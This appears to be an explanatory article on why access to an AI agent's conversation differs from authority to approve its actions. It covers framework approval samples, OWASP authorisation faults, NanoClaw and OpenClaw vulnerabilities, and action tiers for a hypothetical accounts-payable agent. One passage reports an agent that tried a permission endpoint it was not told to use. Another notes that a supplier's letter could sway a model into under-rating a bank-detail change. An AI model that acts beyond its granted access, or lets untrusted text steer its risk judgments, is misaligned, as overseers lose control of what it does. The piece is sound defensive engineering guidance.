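# Conversation access and approval authority in AI agent systems

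## Why access to a conversation is not authority to approve an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. The model only produces text. To pay an invoice or delete a file, it writes a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with given arguments, and the surrounding program runs that function. Because a wrong payment can do more harm than a wrong sentence, many agents stop before a consequential call and wait for a person to approve it. Developers call this "human in the loop".

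Asking a person to approve an agent's action only works if that person has the right to approve it. Software often checks instead whether the person owns, or can open, the conversation in which the agent proposed the action. A *conversation*, or thread, is the stored exchange between a user and an agent, including any paused work. *Conversation access* is the right to own, read or write in it. *Approval authority* is the right to authorise a particular action, within stated limits. The difference hardly matters when someone uses an agent on their own files, because they hold both rights. It matters when different people hold them, as in a company where one employee prepares a payment and another releases it.

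### How an agent pauses and resumes

LangChain is a company that publishes libraries for building agents. Its *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes middleware, which is code that sits between the model and its tools. The developer gives the middleware a policy that lists the tools whose calls must wait for a person and the answers that person may give for each. In one example, the agent reads data without pausing but pauses before writing a file or running a database command. A policy can also depend on a call's arguments, so that the agent pauses for a database command only when the command does more than read data.

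Suppose a user asks such an agent to delete old records.

1. The model writes a response containing a tool call: the name of the database function and, as its argument, the exact deletion command.
2. Before anything runs, the middleware finds the call and compares it with the policy.
3. The call matches, so the middleware interrupts the run. It assembles a request for review with the tool's name, its arguments and the permitted answers, and the program saves the agent's state under the conversation's identifier, the thread ID.
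4. The agent waits. The call is now a *pending action*. With the state in permanent storage, the wait can outlast the program that started it.
5. A *reviewer*, meaning whoever answers, submits a *decision*. Approving runs the call as proposed, editing runs it with changed arguments, and rejecting skips it and gives the model a reason. (LangChain has a further option, in which the person's reply stands in for the tool's result. It suits tools that exist only to ask the user something.)
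6. The application calls the agent again with the decision and the same thread ID. The program loads the saved state and carries on from there.

If the model proposes several such calls at once, each needs its own decision.

CloudWeGo's *Chapter 7*, part of a tutorial for the Eino agent framework, uses the same pattern as LangChain. It teaches developers to pause at a safe point and resume from a checkpoint so that users can confirm sensitive operations. That wording implies that the user is the right person to ask. LangChain's examples leave this open, since the resuming request contains a thread ID and a decision but no field identifying the reviewer. It is reasonable for a library to leave this out, because who may approve a payment depends on the company. The application then has to supply that information. If a developer adds only a check on the thread ID, the application confirms that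 someone has access to the conversation, but not that they may approve the action.

### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent for accounts payable, the bills it owes to suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. Its calls run through a service account with rights in both the payment system and the supplier register. That account is the agent's *execution identity*, the account whose permissions apply when an action runs. Five employees have some connection with the agent's work.

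| Person | Conversation access | Approval authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, a clerk | Owns the conversation | None |
| Dev, a support engineer | May read every conversation | None |
| Ben | None | Payments up to €5,000 |
| Chloe | None | Payments up to €50,000 |
| Eli | None | Changes to supplier records |

Ana asks the agent to work through the week's post. This makes her the *requester*, the person whose conversation led the agent to propose an action. The agent proposes three calls: pay €4,200 to a known supplier, pay €18,400 to a new one, and change the bank details on a supplier's record. All three pause. Changing the bank details moves no money by itself, but every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account, so the company has good reason to guard the change as closely as a payment.

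### Four questions about the reviewer

When someone presses "approve", the software must check, before the call runs, who they are, whether they may open this conversation, whether they may use the approval function at all, and whether they may approve this call with these arguments.

Authentication establishes who someone is, usually with a password or passkey. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software security, distinguishes this from authorisation, which verifies that a particular person may have or do what they ask for. A signed-in user is often not permitted to do everything that the system makes technically possible. Banks apply the distinction even to customers spending their own money. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* requires a signed-in customer to authorise a transfer separately, with the target account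 and amount shown, and requires the bank's server to enforce this. The guidance covers people confirming their own transactions and does not discuss how limits differ between employees. Still, if signing in does not authorise a transfer from one's own account, it can hardly authorise one from an employer's.

The questions about the conversation and the approval function correspond to two well-known faults. OWASP (2023) lists ten main security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. The risk numbered API1 is broken object level authorisation, in which software acts on an object identified in a request without checking whether the user may access it. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of software that shows a shop's financial information to a user of a different shop because nobody wrote the check. The fix is to check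 the user's right to the specific object on every request. Long random identifiers help a little, but OWASP does not accept them as a substitute for this check, since knowing an object's identifier does not give a user the right to access it. For an agent, the object is the conversation and the identifier is the thread ID.

API5, broken function level authorisation, occurs when an ordinary user can perform an operation meant for administrators or another group, perhaps because the software only hid the button from that user's screen. OWASP links the fault to complicated hierarchies of groups and roles, and to an unclear line between administrative and regular functions. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* recommends denying everyone access by default and admitting only members of the appropriate group. For an agent, submitting a decision on a pending action is therefore a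 separate function, and permission to type in a conversation should not include it.

A system can get one of these checks right and the other wrong. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attributes API1 faults to checks that validate access to the function but not to the object. At the hypothetical company, Dev may open Ana's conversation but has no authority to approve anything, while Chloe's job is to approve payments and she has never seen the conversation.

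Suppose the company fixes both faults. Only participants can open a conversation, and only people with an "approver" role can submit decisions. Ana shares her conversation with Ben because she wants his opinion on an invoice. Ben passes both checks, and he is allowed to approve the €4,200 payment. But the system would also let him approve the €18,400 payment, which is more than three times his limit, and the change of bank details, which is Eli's to approve.

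The three calls sit in the same conversation and go through the same approval function. A check that considers only the person, the conversation and the function therefore receives identical inputs for all three calls and must return the same answer each time. The correct answers for Ben are yes, no and no. The two checks cannot produce these answers, however carefully they are written, because they do not examine the facts that distinguish the calls, which are the tool, the amount and the record.

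More roles would help only up to a point. OWASP observes that role-based access control checks whether a person has a role, and that this works poorly for decisions that concern individual objects or involve several factors. It generally prefers rules that compare attributes of the person, the object and the circumstances. Here, the check has to compare an attribute of Ben, his limit, with an attribute of the payment, its amount of €18,400.

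API1 already covers this case if the developer treats the payment, rather than the conversation, as the object and checks whether Ben may approve it. This is a good way to design the check. But the request to resume identifies only a conversation, or at most an interrupt within one, while the amount and the payee are in the saved state. A developer can therefore follow OWASP's rule conscientiously, check the identifier that arrives with the request, and still have checked the wrong object.

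### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Some of the confusion comes from using "authorised" in several senses at once. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines four terms. *Authority* is the range of resources a principal (a user, an agent or a service) may access and the effects it may produce. A *permission* is one specific operation or access that the policy allows. A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

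A grant delegates part of the *user's* authority. Ana can have the agent read invoices and prepare a payment because that is her own job, but she has no authority to release payments, so she cannot delegate it to the agent, however she words the request. That authority has to come from somebody else, through the approval. If Ana gives the approval herself, the agent still has no authority to release the payment.

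The payment would still go through, because the service account is technically able to make it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools that an agent can invoke from the actions that authorisation allows. Here the agent can invoke the payment tool, but it isn't authorised to make this payment. Security engineers have long called such an agent a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its privileges for someone who lacks them.

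The survey's definition of approval mentions confirmation from "a user", but a later example makes clear that being a user does not entitle Ana to approve. In the example, a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one word determines whether confidential data leave the organisation. Restricting the form of the answer does not establish that the source had the right to give it, so Zhou and Zhang require the workflow to check the answer against the source's authorised role. An approve button restricts the answer in the same way. It submits the same word whether Ana or Chloe clicks it, so the click alone does not show that the person had the authority to approve.

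The same distinction applies to documents. A supplier's letter with a new account number may supply the argument for the third call, but it does not authorise the change, even if it includes a statement that it does.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, works through a similar case. A hypothetical employee, Emily, wants to view a company dashboard. She signs in and confirms the access request that the agent will submit for her. Then she mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the agent to give her access directly. The agent tries, and the application refuses. Her sign-in was valid evidence of who she is, and her confirmation was valid evidence that she wanted the request submitted, but neither showed that anyone had approved her access. A designated approver has to do that, and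 the service that changes the permission first checks that this approver still has authority over that dashboard. Vuppala says the scenario grew out of a test in which an agent tried the permission endpoint without being told to. We can't tell from one anecdote how often agents behave this way, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on how often it happens.

By the same reasoning, Ana's confirmation is useful as a check on the call. She has seen the invoices and may well be the best person to notice if the agent misread an amount. Her "yes" is good evidence that the call matches what she asked for, but it is not evidence that the company agrees to pay.

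### Two errors from one check

If the software checks only whether the reviewer owns the conversation, Ana can approve the €18,400 payment because the conversation is hers, even though she lacks the authority to do so. When she presses "approve", the agent resumes and makes the payment. Chloe has the authority to approve it, but the same check would block her because she doesn't own the conversation.

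Loosening or tightening the access check would not stop Ana from approving the payment she requested, because she needed access to the conversation to request it. If anyone who may open the conversation can approve, Dev can approve as well as Ana, but Chloe still cannot. If Ana shares the conversation with Chloe, Chloe can approve, but she can also read everything else in it. If the company restricts approval to the owner again, neither Dev nor Chloe can approve.

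A wrongful refusal is also more likely to be noticed than a wrongful acceptance, which produces no complaint. A refusal annoys Chloe, who will complain or find a way round it, most obviously by telephoning Ana and telling her to press the button. The payment then has real authority behind it, but the record names Ana, and an auditor cannot distinguish it from a payment that Ana released on her own. Vuppala describes the same problem where an agent borrows an administrator's account. The change looks legitimate because a privileged account made it, and the log shows a service account instead of the person who wanted the change.

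If a company ran the agent under Ana's own account instead of the service account, the payment system would reject any payment the agent tried to release, because Ana has no right to release payments. This would prevent the wrongful acceptance, but it would also block payments that Chloe has approved, since those would run under Ana's account too.

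## How agent frameworks receive approval decisions

A company that builds an agent usually relies on a framework to pause and resume it, and starts with the sample code in the framework's documentation. If the sample accepts a decision without checking the reviewer's authority, the finished product may well do the same.

### One endpoint for messages and decisions

*Tool Approval*, from the PHP agent framework Neuron, shows how to attach a rule to a tool, such as requiring approval for ticket purchases above 100. When the model proposes such a purchase, the framework pauses the run and keeps the proposed call as the last message of the conversation. That message holds the tool's name, its inputs, the reason for requesting approval and the status of each call. The user interface uses it to show a card for every call, and locks the input box until someone has decided on all of them.

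The browser then sends the decisions to the same endpoint, or server address, that receives ordinary chat messages. Neuron handles a normal turn and a resumed approval as one operation. According to Neuron, the endpoint "needs only the `threadId`". The sample endpoint builds the agent from that identifier. If the request contains decisions, the endpoint submits them and continues the run. Otherwise it passes the message to the agent.

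If Ana presses "approve" on the €18,400 payment, her browser sends the thread ID and a map that pairs the payment's call ID with the word "approve".

| Step | What the sample code does | What the application must check |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Reads the thread ID from the address | Who sent the request |
| The endpoint chooses a branch | Looks for decisions in the request | For a message, whether the sender may write in this conversation. For a decision, whether the sender may use the approval function |
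| The endpoint submits the decision | Matches it to the stored call by call ID | Whether the sender may decide on this tool call with these inputs |
| The run continues | Makes the payment once every call has a decision | Too late to question the reviewer |

Neuron continues the run as soon as the last decision arrives, so the application has to examine the tool call before it submits any decision. The tool name and inputs are in the stored message. The server should read them from there and ignore any copy the browser sends back.

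Because the endpoint is shared, a developer who notices that anyone can supply any thread ID is likely to make the mistake of adding an ownership check at the top. This protects the messages, but it also makes approval depend on ownership, so Ana can approve and Chloe can't. The endpoint needs to separate messages from approvals first, then apply a different rule to each.

```
receive(person, thread_id, request):
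    if request contains decisions:
        require person may use the approval function
        pending = load pending calls from thread_id
        for each call_id in request.decisions:
            call = pending[call_id], or refuse
            require person may decide on call.tool with call.inputs
        submit the decisions
    else:
        require person may write in thread_id
        send the message
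```

Neuron accepts decisions in parts, so Ben, Chloe and Eli could each answer for one of Ana's three calls. But until the last answer arrives, a later submission can overwrite an earlier one. If Chloe rejects the €18,400 payment while Eli is still looking at the bank details, a later request can turn her rejection into an approval. The loop above therefore has to run on every submission, including one that only revises an earlier decision.

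### LangSmith: handlers on threads and runs

LangChain sells a platform called LangSmith, whose Agent Server runs agents built with the company's LangGraph library. Developers can set their own access rules by writing an authentication handler, which identifies the sender of each request, and authorisation handlers, which determine whether that person may create, read or change a resource such as a thread. The hosted service requires a valid API key by default, while the self-hosted version has no authentication until the developer adds it.

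Authentication alone does not stop users from reaching each other's resources. When LangChain announced the feature, it warned that any signed-in user could reach every resource until the developer also wrote an authorisation handler. The handler in that announcement records who created each thread and gives only that person access. For approvals, this is the same ownership check that admits Ana and blocks Chloe.

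A run is one execution of the agent on a thread. Runs mostly inherit the thread's permissions, but creating a run has its own handler. Resuming after an approval creates a run, so this handler seems like the natural place to check the reviewer's authority. LangChain says this handler receives more arguments than the others but doesn't say whether they include the reviewer's decision, so a developer would need to confirm this before relying on it. Even if the decision is included, the handler would have to load the amount and the payee from the saved state.

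Code inside the agent is better placed to check approval authority. The server passes the authenticated user's details to every step of the LangGraph program. A step that runs directly after the pause can check whether that user has authority to approve the tool and arguments in the saved state, and stop if not. The thread's handlers must still allow Chloe to access the thread. If the developer also follows LangChain's suggestion and uses the same user details to give the agent the user's own credentials, the steps after Chloe's approval may run with her credentials, although the conversation is Ana's.

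LangChain also runs agents for developers. Its *Resolve an interrupt* documents a call that ends one of these agents' pauses for a human without sending new input. The call takes a thread ID and an API key, and the server rejects keys without access to the workspace. But a company's application may use one key for all its users, in which case nothing in the request distinguishes one user from another.

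### OpenAI, Ably and Cloudflare

The OpenAI Agents SDK runs inside the developer's own program, so it has no endpoint to protect. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a paused run returns a list of interruptions, and the program calls a function to approve or reject each one. The function has no documented option for naming a reviewer. If a decision may take a while, OpenAI suggests saving the paused state, for instance in a database. Anyone who can make the application load that state and call the function can then approve or reject the interruptions.

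In OpenAI's worked example, the approval prompt appears in a terminal and the person who started the agent answers it, so the code does not need a reviewer field. A developer who puts the same code behind a company website would need to add that field and the checks that go with it.

In April 2026, documentation from Ably, which sells infrastructure for real-time messaging, showed how to check whether a reviewer is allowed to approve an agent's request. In *Human in the loop*, the agent publishes its request to a channel, a stream of messages that several clients can read. Ably attaches a verified client identifier to each reply. The sample code uses this identifier to look up the person's permissions and refuses the reply if the person is not allowed to approve that tool. Another version compares roles, so that an editor can draft a blog post but only a publisher or administrator can approve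 publishing it.

Both versions set the required role by tool name, so they would reserve the change of bank details for Eli but let Ben approve both payments. The stored call includes its arguments, so a developer could easily add a check on the amount. The JavaScript role check also has a less visible gap. If a tool is missing from the list of required roles, the code computes a required level of −1, which everyone meets. Refusing any decision on a tool without an entry would fix this and follow OWASP's advice to deny by default.

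By October 2026, Ably had a different design and sample. In Ably's *Human-in-the-loop*, any client allowed to publish to the channel can answer, including a program. Before making a bank transfer, the sample code searches the conversation for a response approving that call, but it doesn't check who published the response. The verified identifier is still attached to the message, so the developer can add the check from the April version. The check would add little in Ably's own scenario, where a user starts on a laptop and approves on a phone.

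The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* records an approver's name without verifying it. An expense claim waits until someone calls an approval method with the workflow's identifier and the approver's name, and the approve button in the sample interface always sends "admin" as the name. Another sample writes the approver's ID into a table that Cloudflare describes as an immutable audit log. Preventing later changes to the table doesn't ensure that the ID was correct when it was recorded.

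The same weakness affects Cloudflare's sample for actions that need several approvers. The code rejects a second approval under the same user ID, but it again takes the ID from the caller, so two IDs don't prove that two people agreed. Taking the ID from the signed-in session would fix both samples. The developer could then compare the approver's limit with the expense amount, which the workflow already holds.

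Framework documentation changes often and much of it has no publication date, so the table gives the date on which each page matched its description.

| Framework | Date | What identifies the reviewer | Checked by default or in the sample | Only recorded | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 22 September 2026 | Nothing in the decision | Nothing about the reviewer | The decision and any reason for rejection | Identity, access and authority |
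| LangChain, Agent Server | Undated | An API key, or user details from the developer's handler | A valid key if hosted, nothing if self-hosted | The thread's owner, if a handler adds one | Access rules and authority over the call |
| LangChain, managed agents | 7 June 2026 | An API key | The key's access to the workspace | Nothing about the reviewer | The reviewer's identity and authority |
| OpenAI | 14 April 2026 | Nothing in the decision | Nothing about the reviewer | The decision, in the saved state | Identity, access and authority |
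| Ably, earlier page | 16 April 2026 | A verified client ID or role | Authority over the tool, by name | The approver, in a log line | Limits that depend on arguments |
| Ably, later page | 6 October 2026 | A verified client ID | Permission to publish to the channel | The client ID on the response | Authority over the call |
| Cloudflare | 17 August 2026 | A name that the caller supplies | Nothing about the reviewer | The name, decision and time | A verified identity, access and authority |

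Only Ably's earlier sample checks the reviewer's authority over an action, and none of the samples checks a limit on the amount. Several make the pause depend on the amount or another argument, as in Neuron's rule for purchases above 100. These frameworks can therefore use the argument to determine whether approval is needed, but the samples don't check it when someone responds.

### How finished products ask for approval

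Developer documentation might not represent finished products well, because their makers have had time to add what the samples lack. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. They counted 15 that ask a person to approve actions while the agent is running.

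The systems differ in what triggers an approval prompt. In its default mode, the coding agent Claude Code prompts the user before each action. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and prompts the user only when an action would reach outside it. Cursor, a code editor, estimates an action's risk and prompts the user if the risk is above a threshold. Other triggers include an action matching a listed dangerous pattern or a rule written by the user. Microsoft's Agent Framework can also prompt the user when the agent's confidence in a step is too low.

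How much one decision covers also varies. Claude Code, Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus ask about single commands. LangChain and ChatGPT's Actions ask about single tool calls. The coding agent Devin asks about a whole plan and later about the finished code. GitHub's Copilot CLI can apply one decision to an entire session.

The simplest approval prompt offers only "allow" and "deny". The most common kind in production also lets the reviewer save the answer, so that one click authorises later actions too. LangChain lets the reviewer edit the tool call, while Devin and Microsoft's framework accept comments. Cursor gives administrators graded settings: allow, warn, require further verification, or deny.

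Wang and colleagues coded six features of each approval mechanism: the trigger, the granularity, the options, the object of the approval, the measures against fatigue and the information on the screen. They had no category for who may answer an approval request, because they were studying how to tell whether an agent's action matches the user's intent, and the user is the right person to judge that. Many of the systems are also coding tools that people run on their own projects.

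The study compared approval designs in detail but did not code for whether the 15 systems check the reviewer's authority, so it can't show that they lack such checks. Someone choosing a product for accounts payable will have to ask about this separately.

### NanoClaw and OpenClaw: missing checks in released software

NanoClaw is an open-source agent system that sends approval requests as cards in messaging apps such as Slack. Cohen (2026) introduced its second version in April in *NanoClaw V2*, writing that "Every sensitive action needs a human name on it" and that whoever approves an action is accountable for it. A name provides that accountability only if the person was entitled to approve the action.

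NanoClaw versions before 2.1.17 did not check the responder's role when handling an answer to an approval request. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56402* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a valid identifier for the pending question was enough to approve or reject privileged actions such as installing a package. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the vulnerability its number, classed the fault as missing authorisation and rated it 7.1 out of 10. The OSV entry links to pull request 2478 in NanoClaw's repository and to the commit that repaired the fault. A sound handler first looks up the responder's role and accepts the answer only if that role permits it.

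Version 2.1.7 of NanoClaw, dated 11 June 2026 in its *Releases*, began recording which user had acted on an approval card. For the five days until version 2.1.17, released on 16 June, the software recorded who had answered without checking whether their role allowed them to. The role check is missing from the 2.1.17 release notes, which cover an installation change, a gateway upgrade and billing errors, so an operator who relied on them would have had no reason to hurry the update. Two days later, version 2.1.19 let operators name one required approver for messages between two agents, so that only this person or an owner can release them.

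A role may also apply only to some objects. OSV's *CVE-2026-56694* (2026) describes a fault in how NanoClaw approved new messaging channels, which was fixed in version 2.1.0. The software did not check that an administrator had rights over the group of agents the channel would connect to, so an administrator of one group could make a decision that affected another.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people also use through chat apps, has had three related faults. In one, the function for approving commands required a special approvals permission when a client called it directly, but GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) reports that the chat route called it with the program's own internal privileges. A client with permission only to write messages could therefore decide on pending commands, which is a confused deputy flaw in the approval mechanism. The fix, which Miggo's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h*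 attributes to version 2026.2.2, makes the chat route require the approvals or administrator permission from the client that sent the message.

A month later, OpenClaw version 2026.3.28 began enforcing its list of approvers when an approval arrived as text through the messaging service Discord, which earlier versions had failed to do, according to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026). In July, GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026) reported that people authorised only to approve commands could also approve plugin actions through Slack, because the software checked both kinds of approval against the command approvers.

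Reviewers of such code should therefore trace every route by which a decision can arrive, whether from a button, a typed message or an API call. It helps to put the check in the one function that applies decisions, since all the routes lead there, but each route must also pass on the identity of the person who answered. OpenClaw's function already had a check in February, which passed because it examined the program's identity rather than the person's.

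### What a framework can leave to the application

A general library can't supply the approval rule because the rule depends on the company. A fixed rule, such as letting only administrators approve, would stop Ana and Dev from approving. It would also stop Ben and Chloe unless the company made them administrators, which would give them far more power than they need. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, application authorisation is a separate layer from an agent's permission prompts and operating system isolation, and it "exists only if you write it".

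So the frameworks have good reason to leave the decision to the application, as long as they tell developers in their documentation that they have to make it. LangChain does this fairly clearly for thread access, warning that authentication alone leaves every resource open. Ably at least states explicitly in its October documentation that any client with publishing rights can answer. Neuron correctly says that the framework requires only a thread ID at the endpoint, but without a warning, developers could easily assume that a thread ID is enough to make the endpoint safe.

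Better documentation would help only the people who read it. A library could go further by requiring the application to supply a function that takes the reviewer and the pending call and returns yes or no, and by resuming only if that function exists. The library itself would need no information about the company's roles. This requirement would burden the many developers whose users approve actions on their own files. For them, the library could offer a setting that accepts an answer from the same conversation, provided that the developer has to choose it by name.

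OpenClaw's plugin toolkit lets a developer mark an approval result as implicit same-chat authorisation when the plugin is meant to accept an approval merely because it comes from the same chat. Without that mark, OpenClaw treats the result as explicit authorisation of the approver. A code reviewer can search for the mark to find every place where a developer has relied on same-chat approval, but the mark doesn't make such approval suitable for payments.

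## Setting action tiers and reviewer limits

Even if a library makes the application supply its own approval check, someone still has to decide whether Ben can approve a payment of €18,400. That is seldom the developer's decision. Most companies set rules for this long before they had an agent, in a payment policy, the list of signatories they gave their bank or the settings of their accounting software, and the approval check should copy those rules.

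If a developer makes up a rule instead of copying the company's policy, for example that any manager may approve any payment, the company ends up with two rules for the same act. Staff whose payment fails under the stricter rule can then send it through the agent. Copying the policy also lets an auditor compare it with the software's rules line by line.

### Where authority already exists

In finance, a payment limit caps the amount that one person may release, and dual control requires two people to act before money moves. Usually one enters the payment and the other releases it, and many companies add a second releaser above a set amount. Ana's company already works this way. The agent now enters payments, which used to be part of Ana's job, but that is no reason to change who releases them.

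In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with financial and technology companies. It proposes a design for applying such rules to agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the checkpoint first confirms that the agent is on a register. A *controls repository* holds the institution's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and users' mandates. A *disposition engine* checks the proposed action against those rules and assigns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute automatically, or observe. An append-only log records each result.

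For the €18,400 payment, the repository would hold the company's limits, and the engine would escalate the call because no rule lets the agent pay that much alone. SAFR provides a place to record the limit, but the institution sets the amount. A company also cannot cite SAFR as the source of anyone's authority, because it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released an open-source implementation for companies to experiment with.

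MAS plans to keep the same division in a trial of agents that move company funds. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that the company will set the agent's mandate, while the banks will set the controls and the terms on which they accept each instruction. An instruction therefore has to satisfy both the company's mandate and the bank's rules, and passing the bank's checks does not show that the right person in the company approved it.

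American rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, such as opioids, separate preparing a prescription from approving it. Under part 1311 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribing software may let a practitioner's human agent, such as a nurse or a secretary, enter the data for a prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it. Signing requires two-factor authentication. A nurse who may open the patient's record and fill in every field of the prescription still has no right to sign it, and Ana is in the same position with a payment.

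Part 1311 also governs who can grant permission to sign prescriptions. One designated person enters the permission in the software, and a second, who must be a registered practitioner, confirms it with two-factor authentication. Without this rule, an administrator who isn't allowed to sign prescriptions could give himself permission.

Software teams have a comparable control for deployment, the step that puts a new version of a program into service. On GitHub, a site where developers store and release code, a team can protect its production environment by naming up to six people or groups as required reviewers. A release to that environment waits until one of them approves it. The developer who wrote the code and started the release might not be on the list, and an optional setting stops reviewers from approving releases they started themselves. The list applies only to that environment,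 so the same release can go to a test server without approval.

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A July 2026 amendment postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the duty would not normally apply to Ana's company.

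The article's conditions are still a good test of a reviewer, because a person can meet one and fail another. Dev may understand the agent better than anyone else in the company, but that competence doesn't give him authority. Chloe has authority, but if nobody has shown her how the agent matches invoices to orders, she lacks the training to spot a bad match. Formal authority can also be weak in practice. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, argues that reviewers must be able to object without penalty, or none of them will. If Chloe's manager judges her by how quickly suppliers get paid, she has a reason to press "approve".

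Existing rules do fall short in one respect, because people wrote them for work done at human speed. Nobody limited how many suppliers a clerk could write to in a minute, because no clerk could write to many. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, makes the related point that agents act at machine speed while the policies and mandates that govern them still change at human speed. Where an agent can do something that no existing rule covers, the company needs a new rule, and whoever would be accountable for the damage should set it.

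### Sorting actions into tiers

An *action tier* is a class of actions that need the same level of approval. With tiers, the company doesn't have to write a separate rule for every tool, and reviewers can focus on the calls that can do the most harm. Five properties are enough to sort the accounts-payable agent's calls into tiers.

| Property | Example in a lower tier | Example in a higher tier |
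|---|---|---|
| Effect | Reading an invoice | Releasing a payment |
| Amount | €4,200 | €18,400 |
| Reversibility | Saving a draft payment, which Ana can delete | Sending a transfer, which the company may never get back |
| People affected | Writing to one supplier | Writing to every supplier |
| Novelty of the recipient | An account the company has paid for years | An account it has never paid |

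SAFR uses a similar list to calibrate its outcomes. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, gives the factors as reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the impact on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Boksic, whose employer Treblle sells software for monitoring APIs, also warns that a company can't detect an anomaly unless it has a record of what is normal. The warning serves Treblle's interests, but it is correct. An accounts department already has a record it can use to judge novelty, because its payment history shows whether it has paid a supplier before, and to which account.

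MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told a conference in November that controls should grow stronger with an agent's discretion as well as with the impact of its actions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. For the same amount, a payment deserves a closer look if the agent had to work out the payee from an ambiguous letter than if it copied the payment from a matched order, which involves little discretion.

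It is safer to base an action's tier on its effect, and let each of the other properties raise the tier but not lower it, than to average a score for each property. The change of bank details has an amount of zero and affects only one supplier, so it would get a low average despite the risk to every later payment. When the tier starts from the effect, the change needs approval even though the amount is zero.

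*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, offers a baseline with three tiers. Read-only operations run without approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. One reviewer can still be enough if the company's risk policy allows it. Software chooses the tier based on fixed facts (the kind of action and the resource it touches) and signals at the time of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies.

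AWS advises against letting a language model set an action's tier if the model has read the same untrusted content as the agent. A supplier's letter might describe its new account number as a routine correction, and a model that reads the letter might put the change in a low tier. AWS therefore recommends that ordinary rules in code make the final decision. A model's opinion can be an additional input if a rule re-checks it. The simplest such rule lets the model raise a tier but never lower one.

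*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform of the same name, where scientists use AI coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. The platform has three levels of autonomy, based on the agent's freedom rather than the action's risk. At *assist*, the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At *approve*, the default, it makes changes and runs commands itself but needs the user's confirmation for some of them. At *autopilot*, it acts without confirmation. The team has not yet moved any class of action to autopilot.

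The details of the middle level came from experience with the running system. The agent may edit files freely inside the user's project folders. Any write elsewhere in the user's home directory needs confirmation, because the agent could otherwise change the settings that determine its own permissions. Submitting a computation to the shared machines also needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. The rule on writes outside the project folders carries over to accounts payable. An action that could change the approval rules belongs in the highest tier whatever its immediate effect, and it is better not to give the agent a tool for it at all.

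Studio's levels determine when the software requires approval, and the approver is always the user. The agent runs under the user's account and has no privileges the user lacks, so the user is approving the use of their own rights. This also makes reads without approval safer in Studio than they would be at Ana's company, where the agent reads through a service account. If reads there run without approval, as in AWS's baseline, Ana can ask for a supplier contract or a colleague's expenses that she couldn't open herself, and the agent will fetch them. Before a company puts reads in the tier that needs no approval, it has to limit them to what the requester may see.

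A third scheme comes from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models. Inspect's *Tool Approval* documentation describes a policy as a list in which each entry pairs an approver with patterns for tool names and, optionally, arguments. The approver may be a person, a built-in rule that approves automatically, or the developer's own code. An approver can approve, modify or reject the call, end the current test case, or escalate the call to the next approver in the list. In one example, a program approves shell commands on a permitted list and escalates others to a person. Inspect rejects any call that matches no entry.

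That last default is sound, but a developer can undo it by accident. Several of the examples end with an entry that automatically approves every remaining tool, so a tool added later will run without approval until someone lists it. Short patterns can also match more tools than the developer intended. A name without a wildcard matches every tool whose name begins with it, so an entry that lets "pay" run without approval would do the same for "payroll_export".

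Inspect matches argument patterns as text, so it treats 10 and 10.0 as different values. Text matching works well for a fixed option such as "click" but badly for a limit of €5,000, where the developer would have to code an approver that compares numbers. Inspect's human approver is whoever sits at the terminal, which is right for a researcher running their own test. A company could use the same chain of approvers, with an automatic rule first, then Ben, then Chloe, but it would have to add the limits and identities itself.

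### The authority table

The tier determines how much approval a call needs. The *authority table* lists which role may approve which action, and up to what limit. Here is the table for the hypothetical company.

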